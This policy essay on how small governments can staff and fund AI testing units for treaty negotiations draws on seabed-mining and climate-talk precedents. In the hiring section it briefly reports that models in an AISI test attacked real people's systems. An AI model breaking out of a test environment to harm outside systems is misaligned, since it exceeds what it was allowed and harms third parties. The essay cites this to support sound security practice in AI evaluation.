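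Developing countries had some reason to distrust the model, because an American university had built it with American government money. But its results did not consistently favour the American position. Delegates could also question the researchers, including at seminars that Quaker and Methodist campaigners helped arrange. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who chaired the financial talks, encouraged delegates to use the model.

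Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four negotiations that used models and concluded that a model can act as a mediator if it appears independent and credible. Negotiators can use it to test proposals and find gains for both sides. They can also change position because of its figures, which is less embarrassing than giving in to an opponent. Sebenius warned that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values clash. Such a clash occurred soon afterwards, when the Reagan administration objected on principle to making companies share their mining technology.

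AI negotiators could use a similar tool for compute thresholds. A delegate would enter a proposed limit and see which known models it would cover, or how quickly a country could break it with hidden chips. The calculations are fairly simple, but delegations would need to inspect the assumptions, and someone outside the main labs would have to maintain the data.

### Asking better questions of a borrowed model

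The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, later turned to MIT again for a financial model. The African Group, a bloc of 47 countries, submitted a detailed critique. The Commonwealth Secretariat records that the Authority's council then planned to have MIT revise the model to include approaches proposed by the African Group, China and Germany. At Germany's suggestion, the council also set up a working group to review MIT's comparison of the alternatives, according to the Authority's *Report of the Chair on the outcome of the first meeting* (2022).

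When MIT suggested royalties, it assumed that mining companies would pay 25% corporate tax to the country that sponsored them. The African Group (2022) pointed out that two thirds of the published sponsorship agreements exempted the companies completely.

Suppose a mine sells $1 billion of metal a year and makes $300 million before royalties and tax. A royalty of 5% of sales costs it $50 million, and a 25% tax on the remaining $250 million costs another $62.5 million. If the mine is exempt from the tax, it pays $50 million instead of $112.5 million. The African Group therefore proposed an extra royalty that a company could reduce by the corporate tax it paid, so a fully exempt company would owe the whole amount.

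Finding this problem took far less work than building a financial model, but someone had to read the agreements and know why the tax rate mattered. The bloc also drew up nine tests for a good payment system, based on the seabed treaties and international practice in taxing mines. In March 2023 the African Group (2023) told the working group that one option, a royalty that changed with metal prices, failed six of the tests. The option was still in the chairman's text, so the bloc had not yet won the argument.

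Other delegations borrowed experts from the companies they would regulate. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Mining industry representatives join government delegations at UN talks on deep sea* describes a meeting in Jamaica where Japan's delegation included seven representatives from each of two state-backed mining ventures. The Dutch brought two employees of a firm developing seabed equipment, and Jamaica's delegation included directors of a company that had obtained an exploration licence in December 2020. Such people know the machinery, but a government should not rely on them to tell it how large a royalty their employers can afford.

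### Lawyers for small islands

Small island states found advisers whose aims were closer to their own. They formed the Alliance of Small Island States in 1990, as governments prepared to negotiate the UN climate convention. Rising seas threatened their territory, but few had a climate scientist or a treaty lawyer to spare. Lawyers from the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a small group in London, advised them, and some joined island delegations.

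In 1994 the alliance submitted the first draft protocol in the process that led to the Kyoto Protocol. The draft called on industrialised countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Three years later in Kyoto, those countries agreed to cut greenhouse gases by an average of only about 5%, and had several more years to do it. Expert drafting gave the islands an early say in what governments discussed, but they lacked the economic weight to get the cut they wanted.

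Later the islands campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C, with analysis from scientists at Climate Analytics, a research group in Berlin. The 2015 Paris Agreement includes 1.5°C as a goal, alongside a firmer commitment to stay well below 2°C. The scientists deserve some of the credit, but the islands also had nearly 40 seats in the talks and moral standing as likely victims.

Donors paid for much of this advice, which made it affordable but dependent on their budgets. Advisers who write a country's text can also push it towards their own priorities, even when they sympathise with the country. An island government could limit this risk by giving its advisers written instructions and keeping one official who had followed the talks from the start.

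Outside advisers would have less information about AI than about climate. Climate scientists publish most of their data and models, whereas a university researcher may know no more about a closed AI model than the ministry does. Advisers could still be very useful on treaty drafting, statistics and open-weight models.

### Sharing a team

Governments that cannot afford a testing team could pay for one together. The network of AI institutes already divides up the work in its joint exercises, but those institutes have their own staff. A regional team would serve countries without such staff. It would also need computing power, a legal entity to house it and agreements with AI labs.

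Access to unreleased models may be the hardest thing for a regional team to get. The lab has to trust employees from many countries, and its home government may trust some of them less than others. The American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have shut out the whole team. A regional team should therefore begin with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

Shared computing is easier to arrange, since testers can rent chips or use them remotely. Members would have to agree in advance whose tests go first, because they are all likely to want the chips just after a worrying model comes out. The country that hosts the chips could also restrict their use. A group could set aside some money to rent from a second supplier.

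A common negotiating staff needs the fewest machines but the most political agreement. The 47 governments in the seabed bloc shared one technical position, and the islands had an obvious common interest in limiting sea level rise. AI divides countries more, because one member of a bloc may want to attract American data centres, another may buy Chinese models, and a third may want strict limits on both. The staff could still write shared briefings, even when they could not speak for every member.

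Africa and Asia had several relevant programmes by 2026, although most deal mainly with spreading the use of AI. The African Union's 2024 strategy, which dozens of African experts helped to prepare, includes plans to build skills, research and computing. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance and count 13 African countries with national strategies or draft policies by July 2025. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali announced plans for a $60 billion AI fund. In October 2025, Southeast Asian leaders agreed to set up a regional AI safety network.

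China has offered to help organise this work more widely. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It also describes a UN resolution on capacity-building and a report by the secretary-general on ways to fund it through voluntary contributions. A conference organisation based in China published the study, whose contributors included Alibaba and Tencent. The study supports putting the UN at the centre of AI governance, which is also the Chinese government's position.

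American help would serve American interests. IFP wants a better-funded CAISI to make American standards "the global default". Even excellent training from either country could leave officials thinking about AI risks the way their teachers do.

The members of a shared team may also want different things from it. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and official statements. All 14 strategies strongly emphasised development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in only two countries, Morocco and Nigeria, and low in six. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased systems, cyberattacks and lost jobs, and they said little about losing control of advanced AI.

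These ratings are the authors' own judgements of official documents, which may not match what governments do. The ratings still suggest how a shared programme could go wrong. A foreign donor might pay to test whether models help people make biological weapons, while an African member mainly wanted to know whether models could fake a candidate's voice before an election. Iluobe and Selvan also worry that governments will neglect slower dangers, such as dependence on foreign systems.

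A shared team could reserve part of its time for tests that all members choose together and divide the rest equally among them. Each government would then need at least one official who can decide what to request.

### A unit of fifteen, in the order of hiring

A government that builds its own unit should probably hire people who can use other institutes' work before people who can add to it. One possible order is:

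| Order | Post | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of unit | Learns what negotiators need and decides which requests to turn down |
| 2 | Senior evaluator | Judges other institutes' tests and, at first, attends a standards committee |
| 3 | Treaty lawyer | Turns technical findings into definitions and annexes |
| 4 | Diplomat | Brings questions from the talks and takes answers back |
| 5 | Operations manager | Handles hiring, contracts and computing bills |
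| 6 | Security engineer | Isolates tests from the internet and protects confidential models |
| 7–8 | Test engineers | Run published tests on open models and adapt them |
| 9 | Chip and data-centre specialist | Checks claims about compute and verification |
| 10 | Statistician | Works out how much of a result could be due to chance |
| 11–12 | Hacking and biology specialists | Judge whether a test reflects a real danger |
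| 13–14 | Standards delegates | Take over the committee work |
| 15 | Local risks tester | Tests models in the country's languages and on its own concerns |

The first four people could support a delegation, because they could read a test report, question it and draft a clause, but they would have to get all their test results from others. The security engineer comes before the test engineers because in July 2026 models in one of AISI's tests attacked real people's systems. A country with an unusual strength, such as a good chip industry, could change the order to use it.

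IFP's estimates for CAISI give a rough idea of the cost. IFP assumes each employee earns $195,200 and costs about $350,000 once benefits, offices and other internal costs are included. It then adds 10% for further overheads, and budgets for outside specialists and computing as shares of the resulting total. The following illustrative budget applies those ratios to a unit of 15.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
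|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15 × $350,000 | $5.25 million |
| Further overheads | 10% of staff costs | $0.53 million |
| Outside specialists | 10% of staff and overheads | $0.58 million |
| Computing | 8% of staff and overheads | $0.46 million |
| Total | | about $6.8 million |

At the same rates, the first four people would cost about $1.8 million. If six governments shared the full unit, each would pay about $1.1 million, or about $2 million if it also employed two people of its own.

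In a country where staff cost half as much as in the United States, the budget would fall by less than half, because specialists from abroad and computing may cost the same. If they did, the total would be about $3.9 million.

The computing budget is tight. Assuming that one Nvidia H100 chip rents for $3 an hour, two servers with eight chips each would cost about $420,000 a year. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the unit would need both servers to run that one model.

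The unit would have about $40,000 left to test closed models over the internet. AISI's test of Kimi K3 in a simulated company network allowed up to a billion tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, a test that used all of them would cost $5,000, so the unit could afford about eight a year. It would have to choose its tests carefully or rely on other institutes' results.

### Why CAISI would cost so much more

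The illustrative unit would cost less than half of CAISI's 2026 budget of about $15 million, a third of which came from a loan. It would cost about a twelfth of the $84 million a year that IFP thinks CAISI needs.

The largest part of IFP's estimate, $24.6 million, would pay for developing tests and standards. Another $13.7 million would go to monitoring AI and running the tests, and $10.2 million to sharing the findings, shaping international standards and working with industry. A small country can avoid most of the cost of developing tests and standards by using tests published by others. It also doesn't need to track every important model in the world, which is part of CAISI's job.

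IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic, since models now master many tests quickly. If IFP is wrong, both CAISI and a small unit would have to spend more on replacing tests. IFP's estimate also applies one salary to all staff, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it devoted the same share of its total government budget to it as Britain does. A test costs about the same whatever the size of the government paying for it, so this figure, though far above $84 million, is a better guide to Britain's commitment than to what CAISI needs.

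### Pay and turnover

AI specialists can earn far more at a lab than on a normal government salary. Britain pays AISI's technical staff an allowance on top of civil service pay. AISI has advertised senior research jobs at up to £145,000, about half of it from the allowance. A ministry can use such an allowance to attract specialists without raising everyone else's salary. In the United States, IFP suggests that CAISI use special appointment powers to pay senior researchers more than the usual federal limit, and that it borrow staff from other agencies for short periods.

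Poorer countries also lose specialists to richer ones. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad, where companies offer higher pay and better equipment. A small unit could bring some of them home for a year or two, or let them work part-time from abroad on projects that do not involve secrets. It could also hire good statisticians and security engineers, who would already have many of the skills it needs, and train them on AI.

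Some turnover is inevitable, and a treaty negotiation can easily last longer than the unit's first team. If people stay for two years on average, a unit of 15 has to replace seven or eight of them every year, or about four if they stay for four years. At least two people should therefore know how to run each important test, and the unit should keep its code, notes and contacts where a successor can find them.

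Money from AI companies causes conflicts of interest even in countries with no labs. The only local expert on large models may consult for an American company or work in a university department funded by one. A ministry that excluded everyone with such ties might have nobody left. It could instead ask advisers to declare who pays them, as the UN panel does, and have someone else review their advice on those companies' products. Unit staff should also write their own account of a test instead of editing one the lab supplied.

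### What the ministry must do itself

A ministry can pay other people to run tests, draft clauses and explain results, but it has to decide for itself which risks it will accept and what it would trade for a stronger rule, because outsiders do not answer to its citizens. Its officials also need to know what to ask. A contractor asked whether a model can write malicious code may correctly say yes without mentioning that the model cannot use it against a defended network.

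A ministry will find it hard to delegate the decision about whose answer to trust. If it hires a second consultant to assess the first, it still has to decide which of them is right. An official can make some progress without running tests by asking who paid for the work, what result would have changed the adviser's mind, and whether anyone has repeated the work. But somebody in government must understand the answers well enough to notice when one is evasive.

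A minister who cannot judge technical work can still find out whether the unit is competent. The OPCW tests chemical laboratories by sending them samples whose contents it already knows. An outside examiner could test the unit in a similar way by training a hidden skill into one open model, leaving another unchanged, and asking the unit to report on both. Missed skills and false alarms should both count against the unit, since either could embarrass the country in a negotiation.

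The unit could also put probabilities on its predictions, such as an 80% chance that an open model will pass a particular test by June. If it makes ten separate predictions at 80% each, about eight should come true. A well-calibrated unit would get five or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so a result that poor would be a reason to examine its methods.

Problems may show up sooner in the unit's everyday work. If the unit cannot reproduce another institute's published result on an open model, or explain why its own result differs, it is not ready to challenge a lab. Briefings that follow a lab's own report almost line by line suggest that nobody is checking the report. If negotiators have stopped calling the unit before they agree to technical wording, the minister should ask them why, because the unit's answers may be wrong, too late or impossible to understand.
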